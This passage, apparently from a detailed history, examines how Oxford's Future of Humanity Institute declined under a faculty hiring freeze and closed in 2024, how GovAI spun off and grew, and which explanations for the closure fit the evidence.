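The freeze only partly explains the shortfall. The award covered three years from July 2018, and FHI could hire, though slowly, for more than two of those years before the freeze removed any chance of catching up. Sandberg also recalls that many applicants were too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. The £13.4 million was the most FHI could receive if recruitment went very well, and FHI might have fallen short of it even with an efficient faculty.

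### Attempts to get round the freeze

FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to make the case for more autonomy to Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university. Former staff told Ough that the approach was not well received. The faculty could ignore a complaint from FHI more easily than one from a donor of that size, but the approach went over the heads of the people whose cooperation FHI needed every day.

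Negotiation worked better, but only for short periods. Ough writes that the hiring freeze "briefly thawed every now and then", but does not say how many people FHI was able to hire or what it had to promise in return.

The fundraising freeze may have had exceptions too. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna fund such grants, reports that in 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers, to be paid through the university. Either the faculty had agreed to take this money or the funder approved it hoping the faculty would.

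Some support for FHI did not pass through Oxford. Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for the institute's administrative and operational costs through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that supports effective altruist projects. It also recommended £1.5 million to Effective Ventures Foundation for office space that FHI shared with several other groups. These grants did not need the faculty's approval, but FHI could not use them to appoint anyone to a university post.

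In 2021, FHI moved to shared offices in Trajan House, a former school building. The nonprofits there could recruit without asking the faculty, but university rules still covered FHI's staff and also banned them from using the building's nap room.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed and led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticized his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, made too little effort to communicate with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. He thought the institute had suffered as a result.

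The letter eventually reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and blamed a culture of extreme openness among effective altruists. He said it "set us back administratively by about a year". Cotton-Barratt said in 2024 that he had hoped the letter would help FHI become the best version of itself.

The letter did not cause the freeze, which was already more than half a year old. It could have made the freeze harder to lift, because in it a senior member of FHI confirmed some of what the faculty may have suspected. Bostrom's estimate of a year holds only if FHI would otherwise have made progress with the faculty, and there is little evidence on whether it would have.

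### Effects on the AI work

The Research Scholars Programme was FHI's main way of bringing in people early in their careers. FHI hoped to correct the narrowness it saw in job applicants by letting scholars explore different questions alongside senior researchers. Ough credits Owain Evans and two scholars with a benchmark that tests how truthfully AI systems answer questions, and says major developers still use it.

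The programme could not survive long without new entrants, since anyone who began a two-year place in 2020 would have finished by 2022. Money was not the obstacle to admitting them. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* (2020) records grants of £1,298,023 for the programme in May 2020, and its *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* (2020) records $939,263 for doctoral places in February 2020. With the 2021 grant, Open Philanthropy had set aside about $5.6 million in two years for early-career researchers, more than a quarter of the total value of its listed grants to FHI.

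Sandberg says FHI eventually lost some of its lead researchers, and especially its junior ones, because of the freeze. Junior researchers on short contracts had good reason to leave an institute that could not hire colleagues or start new projects. Researchers also had other reasons to leave, since AI companies and new nonprofits were recruiting at the same time and FHI had to keep to Oxford's pay scales however much money it had.

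According to Sandberg, it was already "nearly impossible" to arrange a senior post for someone whose discipline belonged to another faculty. This was a serious limitation for work on AI, which needed computer scientists, economists and lawyers as well as philosophers. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, had nevertheless managed to join in 2017.

Sandberg adds that FHI could not hire people without a conventional academic background, such as a research post at an elite university. He says this sometimes prevented it from hiring people from under-represented groups. It would also have excluded many people who had learned about AI safety in companies or by working independently. FHI already had these restrictions before the freeze, which then stopped it from hiring anyone.

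Staff numbers fell partly because the AI governance team, FHI's largest, left in 2021. The team's work continued elsewhere, but when FHI lost the scholars' programme, nobody moved it as a whole to another institution.

Short contracts sped up the decline. If about 11 people a year left as their contracts ended, a staff of 40 would have shrunk to about 23 in the 18 months after the freeze began. Early resignations and the governance team's exit added to the losses.

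Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts, left in June 2022. By then, FHI's headcount had fallen to what it was when she arrived in 2017. Ough reports that she had sometimes worked 22-hour days to keep the institute running, and that the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

Some new AI research began in these years, including a programme on digital minds, led by Robert Long, which examined what it would mean for ethics and policy if AI systems could have experiences. But FHI could not build a team around a new subject the way it had for AI governance in 2017. The freeze covered most of the period between the releases of GPT-3 in June 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, when companies and governments were starting to face in practice the questions FHI had studied for years. In 2022 FHI also lost the ability to update its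 own website.

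## The Centre for the Governance of AI after leaving Oxford in 2021

GovAI, FHI's largest team, avoided most of this decline by leaving. It became an independent organisation in June 2021, according to *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists. By the end of 2025 GovAI had 40 full-time staff, about as many people as FHI employed at its peak.

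### Two accounts of the departure

Sandberg writes that GovAI left the university to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy's administration. GovAI gave a different reason when it announced the move. DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had offered Allan Dafoe a senior post. The university said he could not hold both that post and an Oxford appointment, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment.

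The announcement did not mention the freeze. It said GovAI had already considered becoming a nonprofit, partly because the administrative overhead would be much lower. Most of its members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so it had less need of an Oxford base.

Both accounts can be true if the job offer explains when GovAI left and the restrictions help explain why. The university's refusal ruled out only the existing arrangement. Dafoe could have turned DeepMind down, or the rest of the team could have stayed at FHI without him, but staying was unattractive while FHI could not freely recruit a successor or raise money.

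Each account is incomplete. Sandberg leaves out the job offer, without which GovAI might have stayed longer. GovAI had a reason to be tactful in 2021, because five people at FHI, including Ben Garfinkel and Toby Ord, still needed the university's approval to take prominent roles in the new organisation. Sandberg wrote his account in 2024, when the faculty was closing his institute.

A later statement partly supports Sandberg. Garfinkel, who became acting director when Dafoe became president, wrote in GovAI's annual report for 2021 that leaving Oxford had brought more flexibility in hiring and fundraising, the two activities that the freeze restricted. But Garfinkel was describing a result of the move, which may not have been its purpose.

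GovAI's announcement does not give the university's reason for refusing the dual appointment. Oxford had allowed some computer scientists to keep part-time posts when DeepMind hired them in 2014, but an academic who studies how governments should regulate AI companies has a more obvious conflict of interest if one of those companies employs him.

When GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit in 2021, it worked in the same building as FHI, and Garfinkel still headed FHI's AI governance team. The charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, later called Effective Ventures, acted as GovAI's fiscal sponsor, taking legal responsibility for it and handling its money. The charity's trustees had formal authority over GovAI, although GovAI ran its own affairs. GovAI became fully independent only in 2024, when it finished setting up an American charity with a British subsidiary.

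### Conflicts of interest and the rules on them

GovAI at first planned for Dafoe to remain its co-leader while working at DeepMind. A reader of GovAI's announcement objected that this was a severe conflict of interest. Regulation can affect Alphabet's share price, so a DeepMind employee would have a stake in what GovAI said about regulation and which subjects it avoided. The reader quoted GovAI's research agenda, which included the questions of when states should take control of AI companies and what legal tools they could use.

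The reader later withdrew a claim that Alphabet was obliged to maximize its share price. The objection does not depend on that claim, because most people are reluctant to harm their employer whatever its legal duties.

GovAI replied that it would go on studying regulation. It said its policy work had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation, or praised particular companies. It planned a board with no majority from industry, government or academia. People with a clear conflict of interest would also withdraw from affected decisions, such as whether to publish a ranking of how responsible AI companies were.

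This answered only part of the objection. A centre afraid of offending companies would also seldom call for more regulation, so GovAI's record of neutrality did not show that it was free of influence. Withdrawing from a decision helps only after somebody has proposed a ranking, not when people avoid proposing one because they expect it to cause trouble.

The final arrangement gave Dafoe less power than GovAI had planned. He advised the organisation and chaired its advisory board, while Garfinkel had final authority over most decisions. Under GovAI's published rules, anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest should withdraw from the decision, and anyone with a strong conflict should also give no opinion or other input that might bias it. So if GovAI were considering a ranking that included DeepMind, Dafoe should not vote on it or comment on a draft.

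Like Dafoe, other members of the first advisory board had such ties. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were directors of OpenAI until November 2023, and Ajeya Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder. The fifth member was Ord, of FHI. The board could only make recommendations, which GovAI promised to follow.

GovAI also adopted a rule that it does not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organisations. The same reader had asked for a permanent ban, arguing that the mere prospect of company money could influence an organisation. More generally, GovAI promised to refuse any donation that it believed might compromise its independence or accuracy.

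The rule does not cover donors who own part of an AI company. The technology investor Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research all invested in Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021. All three were also among GovAI's first funders, Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy. They may have invested out of the same concern about AI risk that led them to fund GovAI, but a law that hurt Anthropic would still have reduced the value of their shares.

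GovAI removed one donor's name from its 2021 annual report at the donor's request, so outsiders cannot check all of its donors. GovAI told a reader that this donor was a nonprofit whose own funding came from outside the AI industry.

Dafoe left the board in 2024, which ended the conflict of interest that readers had first complained about. In May 2026 GovAI's website still described him as chair, so the published rules were at least partly out of date. Staff and fellows often go on to work for AI companies, which is a newer source of pressure. Two senior staff members, Anne le Roux and Emma Bluemke, left for Anthropic in 2023 and early 2024. A researcher who hopes to do the same has a reason to criticize possible employers gently, and the rules do not specifically mention future jobs.

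### Staff, money and fellows

Garfinkel still leads GovAI, now as executive director, and Markus Anderljung directs its policy work and research. The table draws on GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Year | Spending | Staff at the end of the year | Fellows | Applications for fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.9m | About 20 | 24 | 670 |
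| 2024 | $6.07m | 30 | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | $11.9m | 40 | 81 | 18,000 |

GovAI's spending tripled in two years. In 2025 it spent almost as much as the $12.25 million that Open Philanthropy committed to the whole of FHI from its three-year award of 2018. Part of the increase was temporary, since about a fifth of the 2025 budget went on premises and equipment, including fitting out a new office. GovAI moved its British staff from Oxford to King's Cross in London that April to be closer to policymakers and a larger pool of recruits.

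GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021, its first year outside the university. Open Philanthropy provided about four fifths of the money from grants to GovAI that the EA Forum listed up to July 2022. In 2024 GovAI expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its costs for two years. It planned to hire a fundraiser that year to find other donors, but a year later it still expected to do so. Its main funders in 2025 were Open Philanthropy (by then called Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (through which Tallinn gives money) and Longview Philanthropy.

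The fellowships are now GovAI's largest programme by number of people. Fellows spend three months on a supervised research project and attend seminars with experts. The first group had four fellows. About one applicant in 28 won a place in 2023, and about one in 220 in 2025. In his introduction to the 2025 report, Garfinkel gives the number of fellows as 74, not 81. He was counting full-time participants, which may explain the difference.

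Former fellows have joined the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, the think tank RAND, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. About 60% have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, according to GovAI. The rest are mostly in graduate study, temporary posts or other fields.

In a 2024 survey by GovAI, former fellows estimated on average that the programme had advanced their careers by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. People are poor judges of what would have happened to them otherwise, and fellows chosen over hundreds of other applicants might have found good jobs without the programme. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be better evidence.

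GovAI also appoints about 15 people a year to one-year research posts and lends some of them to governments. One member of the first group started an organisation for dialogue between American and Chinese AI researchers. GovAI now recruits people specifically to start new organisations, offering them a year of support and $150,000 from partner funders.

Part of GovAI's recent growth has been in the United States. It ran its first fellowship in Washington in October 2025 and opened an office there. The *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* offered $21,000 for three months and let some congressional and think-tank staff take part while keeping their jobs. In London, fellows can also work on projects other than research. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists the UK AI Security Institute among the bodies that supplied such projects in summer 2026.

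### Frontier regulation and computing power

In July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, Anderljung and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that the most capable general-purpose models, which they called frontier models, create three problems for regulators: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a deployed model, and those abilities are hard to keep from spreading.

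A company might train a model to write software and discover after release that it is also good at breaking into computers. The company can add safeguards, but users may find ways round them. If the company has published the model's weights, or someone has stolen them, it cannot recall the copies. A regulator who waits for the first serious attack will therefore act too late.

Anderljung and his co-authors considered self-regulation by companies an important first step, but thought governments would have to help set standards and make companies comply. Options included giving a supervisory authority the power to enforce the standards and requiring a licence for frontier models. They also proposed an initial set of safety standards.

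Licensing was the most controversial option. It can protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and safety tests that a new firm or a university cannot. Several authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would probably have received licences. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded the teaching group fast.ai, replied that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and that governments should instead regulate how people use models.

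Howard's alternative works best when harmful uses are visible and the law can reach the users. It works less well against a criminal who runs a downloaded model in private, the case that most worried Anderljung and his colleagues. But their argument relied on a forecast. No model in 2023 had done enough damage to justify licensing, so readers had to judge how soon one might.

According to GovAI, witnesses soon cited the paper in testimony to both houses of Congress, and the first international scientific report on AI safety also cited it. These citations don't show that lawmakers followed its recommendations. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models, but none requires a licence.

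GovAI has had a more direct influence on how companies comply with the European law. As a vice-chair, Anderljung helped draft the EU's code of practice, which describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their obligations. In 2024, he and four co-authors had argued that rules should start as broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe, and become more specific in some areas over time. This approach suits a field in which nobody yet knows the best tests, but broad principles also give companies more room to interpret their duties in their own favour.

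A regulator must also know which developers to watch. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, GovAI's Lennart Heim and others, explains why governments might use computing hardware to identify them. Advanced chips are easier to detect than data or algorithms, suppliers can refuse to sell them, officials can count them, and very few companies make them. The paper also warns that badly designed controls could invade privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power.

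The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its danger. The EU's law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. If better methods halved the computation needed every year, a model equal to one that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about an eighth of that in 2026 and fall below the threshold. Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computation while it runs, which a training threshold does not count. Ord examined this second problem for GovAI in 2025.

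### Competitors and biological weapons

Much of GovAI's work in 2025 concerned safety frameworks, the documents in which companies describe which risks they will not accept and how they will avoid them. Some frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model. Sophie Williams and four colleagues at GovAI analyzed these clauses and raised several concerns.

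The argument for such a clause is that one company's caution achieves little once another company's model poses the same danger. But if every company reasons this way, the risks add up. Suppose the first unprotected model adds 2 percentage points to the annual risk of a disaster, and each later one adds half a point. The second, third and fourth companies can each truthfully call their contribution small, but the four models together add 3.5 points. In FHI's 2013 race model, developers similarly cut precautions in response to one another.

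Companies also need to know how much danger a given ability creates. Many test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but the scores don't measure how likely an attack is. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), GovAI's Luca Righetti tried to convert test scores into a probability of attack, using past cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events.

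Righetti considered an AI system that enabled an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. According to GovAI's summary, this would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in risk gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from about 1.5% to almost 10%.

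Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates, but all were very uncertain. They could see Righetti's figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had made their estimates independently. Experience will not settle the question soon either, because even at a risk of 1% a year, there would be a 60% chance of no such epidemic in the next 50 years.

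The estimate is also conditional on a model giving people this much help, and it does not show that any existing model does. Righetti found that safeguards could reduce the risk significantly. The estimate is useful because critics can dispute a particular assumption, such as how many people would want to carry out an attack. In a related study, Righetti and forecasting researchers found that language models had already passed thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030.

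### What FHI gave GovAI, and what independence added

Many of GovAI's people came from FHI. Garfinkel had worked there, as had Georg Arndt, GovAI's chief of staff. Three of the five members of GovAI's board in 2025 were former FHI staff: Ord, Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been an administrator at FHI before he helped set up a similar centre at Cambridge. GovAI started with researchers who had spent years working on the subject together, an advantage a new nonprofit would have lacked even if it had hired good researchers.

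GovAI also left Oxford with a research agenda and a list of publications. One of these, a paper by Dafoe, DeepMind researchers and others on how AI systems could learn to cooperate, had led to a new $15 million foundation. GovAI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, already knew the team because its 2018 award to FHI had included money for AI governance staff.

FHI deserves only part of the credit for this, because Dafoe's research group had started at Yale. In a June job advertisement, GovAI (2026) says it was founded at Yale in 2016.

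The value of the Oxford name is harder to judge. It probably helped a young field look respectable in 2018, when few officials took advanced AI seriously. GovAI did not need it to attract people later, since applications for its fellowships grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, after it had left the university.

The clearest benefit of independence was the ability to hire. At its relaunch, GovAI was advertising for a chief of staff and research fellows, while FHI could recruit only during occasional breaks in the hiring freeze. GovAI could also expand its fellowships and open offices in other cities without asking the faculty.

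Independence explains only part of GovAI's growth. ChatGPT and the political response to it created demand for AI policy experts, which would have helped any organisation in the field. GovAI also had to take over work its former hosts had done. Its operations team more than doubled in 2024 as it left Effective Ventures, and it has since hired its own general counsel. Unlike FHI, it could pay for more administrators whenever it took on more researchers.

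## The closure of April 2024 and the explanations given for it

After GovAI left Oxford in 2021, the people who stayed at FHI needed either an end to the freeze or a new home. In the summer of 2022, it looked as if Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, might also help as a new donor. He was planning to give large sums to projects meant to protect humanity's long-term future. People from FHI and the nonprofits that shared its building travelled back and forth to his base in the Bahamas. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI in 2019, told Ough that the mood was "pretty buoyant". Toby Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved.

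FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The scandal embarrassed the effective altruists he had supported, and FHI with them. FHI may not have lost much money, since the fundraising freeze would have made it hard to accept a large gift through Oxford anyway. But its seminars were already tailing off, and Hammond felt the institute "was dying a slow death".

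### The email and the suspension

On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted on Twitter Bostrom's apology for an email he had written in 1996, at the age of 23. Bostrom had sent the email to the mailing list of the Extropians, an online group of people who wanted to use technology to transform human biology. In a discussion of offensive ways of communicating, he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and that he liked the bluntness of the sentence and thought it was true. He added that most people would hear the sentence as hatred, and used a racial slur to express what they would hear.

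Émile Torres had found the email. Torres is a philosopher who once supported longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, and later became one of its harshest critics. Bostrom published the email himself when he learned it was about to come out.

In the apology, Bostrom completely repudiated the email and said he had first apologized for it within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to unequal social outcomes and sometimes to differences in cognitive capacity. He took no position on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, saying the question was outside his expertise. Torres and other critics took both the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology, and a former colleague called it insensitive.

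The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated him, and he could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. His staff asked the university what would happen to the institute, but according to Ough, the university refused to discuss this with them because the decision was a matter for the director. So for about seven months, the university would not discuss FHI's future with anyone who worked there.

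In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist or think he held racist views, and that it considered his apology sincere. He then returned to his duties.

### The rescue plans and the end

In these years, FHI's senior staff considered several ways to save the institute. Bostrom could have kept control of the research and handed the management to a chief executive. This would have dealt with one of the complaints in Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter, but the faculty would still have controlled hiring and money. FHI could also have joined one of Oxford's colleges, which govern themselves, or left the university as GovAI had done. Staff were reluctant to leave Oxford because they valued the connection.

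They also discussed a transfer to the Faculty of Physics, but it never happened. Staff told Ough they suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging it, though no document or named witness has confirmed this.

The physicist Shivaji Sondhi has since worked with several of the same people. He directs the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*, a programme of small-group discussions with Sandberg as its research lead and Ord as an affiliate. Bostrom spoke there in May 2026. However, the programme is weak evidence that the transfer would otherwise have succeeded, because a discussion series needs far less from its host than an institute with employees and grants.

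Some people at FHI may have been preparing to leave before the faculty made its final decision. The Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a company whose director had worked at Oxford in the same field, appeared on the British company register in August 2023. A commenter in the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday* noted that by the time of the closure, Bostrom's website listed him as the company's principal researcher.

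In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, including senior researchers who had stayed through earlier renewals. Most of the other staff had already left because of the freeze, which began in late 2020. A three-year contract signed just before the freeze would have expired in late 2023.

Hammond heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who interrupted him at his desk to say he would have to return his computer. Bostrom was abroad, working on a book. He told Ough that the closure was a relief, because he had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out".

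FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Ord organized a farewell at an Oxford pub, where he said the institute's death had been "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. He then posted the closing statement on FHI's website. In it, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty and did not mention FTX or the email.

### The university's reasons

Oxford gave the press at least two short statements. It told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on the closure after such a review. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, includes another statement, in which the university called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. Oxford praised FHI's contribution in both statements but did not explain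 why closing it would improve the structure of research.

Bostrom told Ough that the university gave a more specific reason, which was that it did not have the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. He asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the university said no. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

Both Bostrom and the university had some interest in the answer that the closure had nothing to do with the email. Bostrom would naturally prefer that explanation. The university had just cleared him of holding racist views, so it would have been awkward to tell him that he had lost his institute because of the email.

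A shortage of administrators is easier to believe for 2019 than for 2023, because FHI had shrunk a great deal by 2023 and had fewer contracts and expense claims to handle. But it had also lost experienced administrators of its own, such as Tanya Singh, so it might have needed as much help from the faculty as before. FHI could have hired more administrators if the faculty had let it recruit, so the hiring freeze was probably one cause of the shortage.

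Within four months of the closure, Ough writes, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, promising a community for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. He assumes that the university meant it to replace FHI, with entirely new staff and more attention to classical philosophy. The announcement suggests that the faculty objected to something about FHI other than its interest in the future of AI. It does not prove that the stated reason was false, since a new lab may start small and bring its own administrators.

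### Testing the explanations against the dates

People who knew FHI have offered five main explanations. A complete explanation must cover both the freeze of 2020 and the decision of late 2023. The freeze matters more, because it would eventually have left the institute without staff even if nobody had decided to close it.

| Explanation | Fits the freeze of 2020? | Fits the decision of late 2023? |
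|---|---|---|
| The faculty obstructed FHI | Yes | Yes |
| FHI managed the relationship badly | Yes | Yes |
| FHI outgrew the faculty | Yes, it had just reached its peak | Poorly, it had shrunk |
| They valued different kinds of work | Partly, since the difference was much older | Yes |
| Scandals damaged FHI's reputation | No, they came two years later | Possibly |

### Obstruction and mismanagement

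Bostrom and Sandberg put most of the blame on the faculty. Bostrom described a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell, and Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". A former member of the team told Ough that the faculty once moved so slowly that FHI lost someone it was trying to hire. Another wondered whether other academics resented FHI's success, since status is often zero-sum.

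There is strong evidence that the faculty's rules harmed FHI but only weak evidence about the faculty's motives, because an overworked office can cause the same delays as a hostile one. The fundraising freeze is the most suspicious measure, since a faculty short of administrators could have asked donors to pay for more of them. But each grant also brings contracts and reports, so a faculty that was not hostile might still have wanted to stop taking new grants until it had caught up.

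Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty for four years as an FHI administrator, put more of the blame on FHI. Ough quotes his remark that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". After the closure, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Bostrom's poor management of the relationship was probably the largest single cause. He believed the relationship could have been repaired in his time, and that he had partly repaired it.

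He thought Oxford had behaved very badly at times, and he compared the later years to a failing marriage in which each side sees everything the other does in the worst light. But he considered Oxford's bureaucracy fairly normal for such a large, old institution. He thought Bostrom, who had chosen to work there and had benefited from its reputation, should have learned to work within its rules or moved elsewhere.

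Ó hÉigeartaigh left for Cambridge years before the freeze, so he is a better witness to how the trouble started than to the faculty's thinking in 2020. Another former administrator, who had three and a half years' experience of the faculty, respected his view but divided the blame differently, and compared the job to being caught between two belt grinders.

Sandberg accepts part of this criticism. He wrote that FHI had not invested enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with the faculty, and that it had several times made serious mistakes in its messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take them. These admissions are good evidence because they weaken his own case against the faculty.

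Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, went further, telling Ough that Bostrom led the institute autocratically and ignored signs that something was wrong. She said stubbornness might be useful in a philosopher, but not in the head of an institute that has to deal with difficult politics. She also thinks much of FHI's research was poor.

Obstruction and mismanagement could easily have reinforced each other. If FHI ignored a rule, the faculty had a reason to check its next request more carefully, and the resulting delays would give FHI's staff a reason to avoid the faculty the next time. After several years of this, each side could truthfully complain about the other's conduct. They mainly disagree about whether a more cooperative FHI would have escaped the freeze.

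### Size and academic value

In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a personal post from the week of the closure, Sandberg blamed neither side so directly. He compared Oxford to a coral reef, where old institutions have grown on top of one another and left many small holes for colourful fish. FHI was a fish that "grew too big for its hole" and had to either remain exposed or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours. He concluded that a growing organisation has to change its relations with its surroundings as well as its internal structure.

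The explanation fits the freeze well, since the freeze came soon after FHI reached its peak size. FHI also employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. But size alone does not explain why the faculty ended the contracts in 2023, when FHI was much smaller. By then the faculty may have been unwilling to let FHI grow again.

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that other academics cite, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom said that the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and then, 40 years later, hiring a successor to teach the same subject. FHI wanted to be able to change subjects quickly. An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute.

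Some outsiders shared this low opinion. One participant in *FHI has shut down yesterday* sympathized with Oxford, saying that FHI had blurred the line between research and activism and citing its proposal for a national biosecurity institute. Another replied that social scientists regularly publish policy recommendations, many of them far more controversial. The reply is fair, although a philosophy faculty may be less used to such papers than an economics or politics department.

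FHI's practical influence had some value to the university, because Britain's national research assessment counts effects outside academia as well as publications, and FHI's work on AI had supplied an impact case for it. But the people who did FHI's paperwork might have gained little from that.

The difference in values dates back to 2005, so it cannot explain by itself why the faculty acted in 2020. The explanation is more convincing when combined with FHI's growth. Each new researcher added to the faculty's workload, but many wrote reports and policy papers that the philosophers did not value highly. The workload therefore grew faster than the benefits the faculty recognized.

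### Damage to reputation

Torres has called the email the last straw, which implies that there was already serious trouble. The dates fit that description. The hiring freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed and slightly longer before the email became public, so neither event can have caused the freeze. Either could still have influenced the final decision to close the institute.

Elon Musk's support had also become a liability. He had funded the institute's AI research only once, in 2015, but nine years later *The Guardian* put his name in its headline about the closure. If the university wanted to avoid bad publicity, it might well have decided that FHI was no longer worth the trouble.

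Apart from what the university told Bostrom, the best evidence that the email was not the deciding factor comes from a commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday* who had taken part in a review of FHI's position within Oxford and its options. The commenter says the review took place before the controversy over the email, when relations with the faculty and the university were already "highly dysfunctional". If this is right, the university was reconsidering FHI's place before January 2023. The commenter does not say what the review recommended, and closure may not have been among the options.

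The order of events in 2023 fits either view. The faculty made its decision within a few months of clearing Bostrom. The university no longer had disciplinary grounds for removing him, but it could let contracts lapse without a finding of misconduct. Letting them lapse would have been a convenient way to part with a controversial director, but also the natural next step for a faculty that had been restricting FHI for three years.

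The email probably harmed FHI most by leaving it without a director while it looked for a new home. A college or another faculty would have had good reason to wait for the result of the investigation before agreeing to take FHI in. When Bostrom returned in August, at most four or five months remained before the faculty's decision. The email could have contributed to the closure in this way even if, as the university told him, it was not a reason for closing FHI.

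### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the closest thing to a control case. It belonged to the same faculty and studied how people can do the most good, including by reducing existential risk. EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* dates GPI's founding to January 2018, with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a commitment of another £2 million from two private donors. GPI shared FHI's largest funder and some of its main interests, but it kept hiring while FHI could not.

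GPI also had closer links than FHI to the people around FTX. It employed William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism whom Cherwell describes as a friend of Bankman-Fried. If the faculty had wanted to get rid of anyone connected with FTX, GPI would have been an obvious target, but it stayed open for more than two and a half years after FTX collapsed. Sometime after February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended another £2,395,000 for GPI's operating costs, partly through the university. GPI's treatment is hard to reconcile with the view of a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who told Ough that Oxford seemed to have a grudge against the movement.

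GPI was a more conventional academic institute than FHI. Its founding director, Hilary Greaves, was a philosophy professor at Oxford. Vivalt explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves. According to the Global Priorities Institute, its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals and held 20 academic workshops. Young economists from its training programme went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. Ough calls GPI less zany than FHI and easier for other academics to understand.

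The comparison with GPI makes it unlikely that the faculty froze FHI because it objected to all research on humanity's long-term future or to all money from Open Philanthropy. Something particular to FHI probably mattered. But GPI differed from FHI in leadership, publications and the size of its grants, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences protected GPI.

GPI closed at the end of July 2025, a little over 15 months after FHI. GPI's closing page gives no reason. Ough's book, printed weeks earlier, described GPI as having survived the faculty's bureaucracy.

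If GPI closed because the faculty restricted it or forced it to close, FHI's bad manners would seem a less important cause of FHI's own closure, because a more conventional institute would have closed too. If GPI closed because it ran out of money or its leading researchers wanted to work elsewhere, its closure would reveal little about the faculty.

Either way, the faculty treated the two institutes differently between 2020 and 2024, so GPI is still useful evidence about what caused the freeze. It is no longer good evidence that FHI would still exist if it had published more journal papers and answered its emails, because GPI did much of what FHI's critics recommended and lasted seven and a half years, compared with more than 18 for FHI.

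### Records that could settle the question

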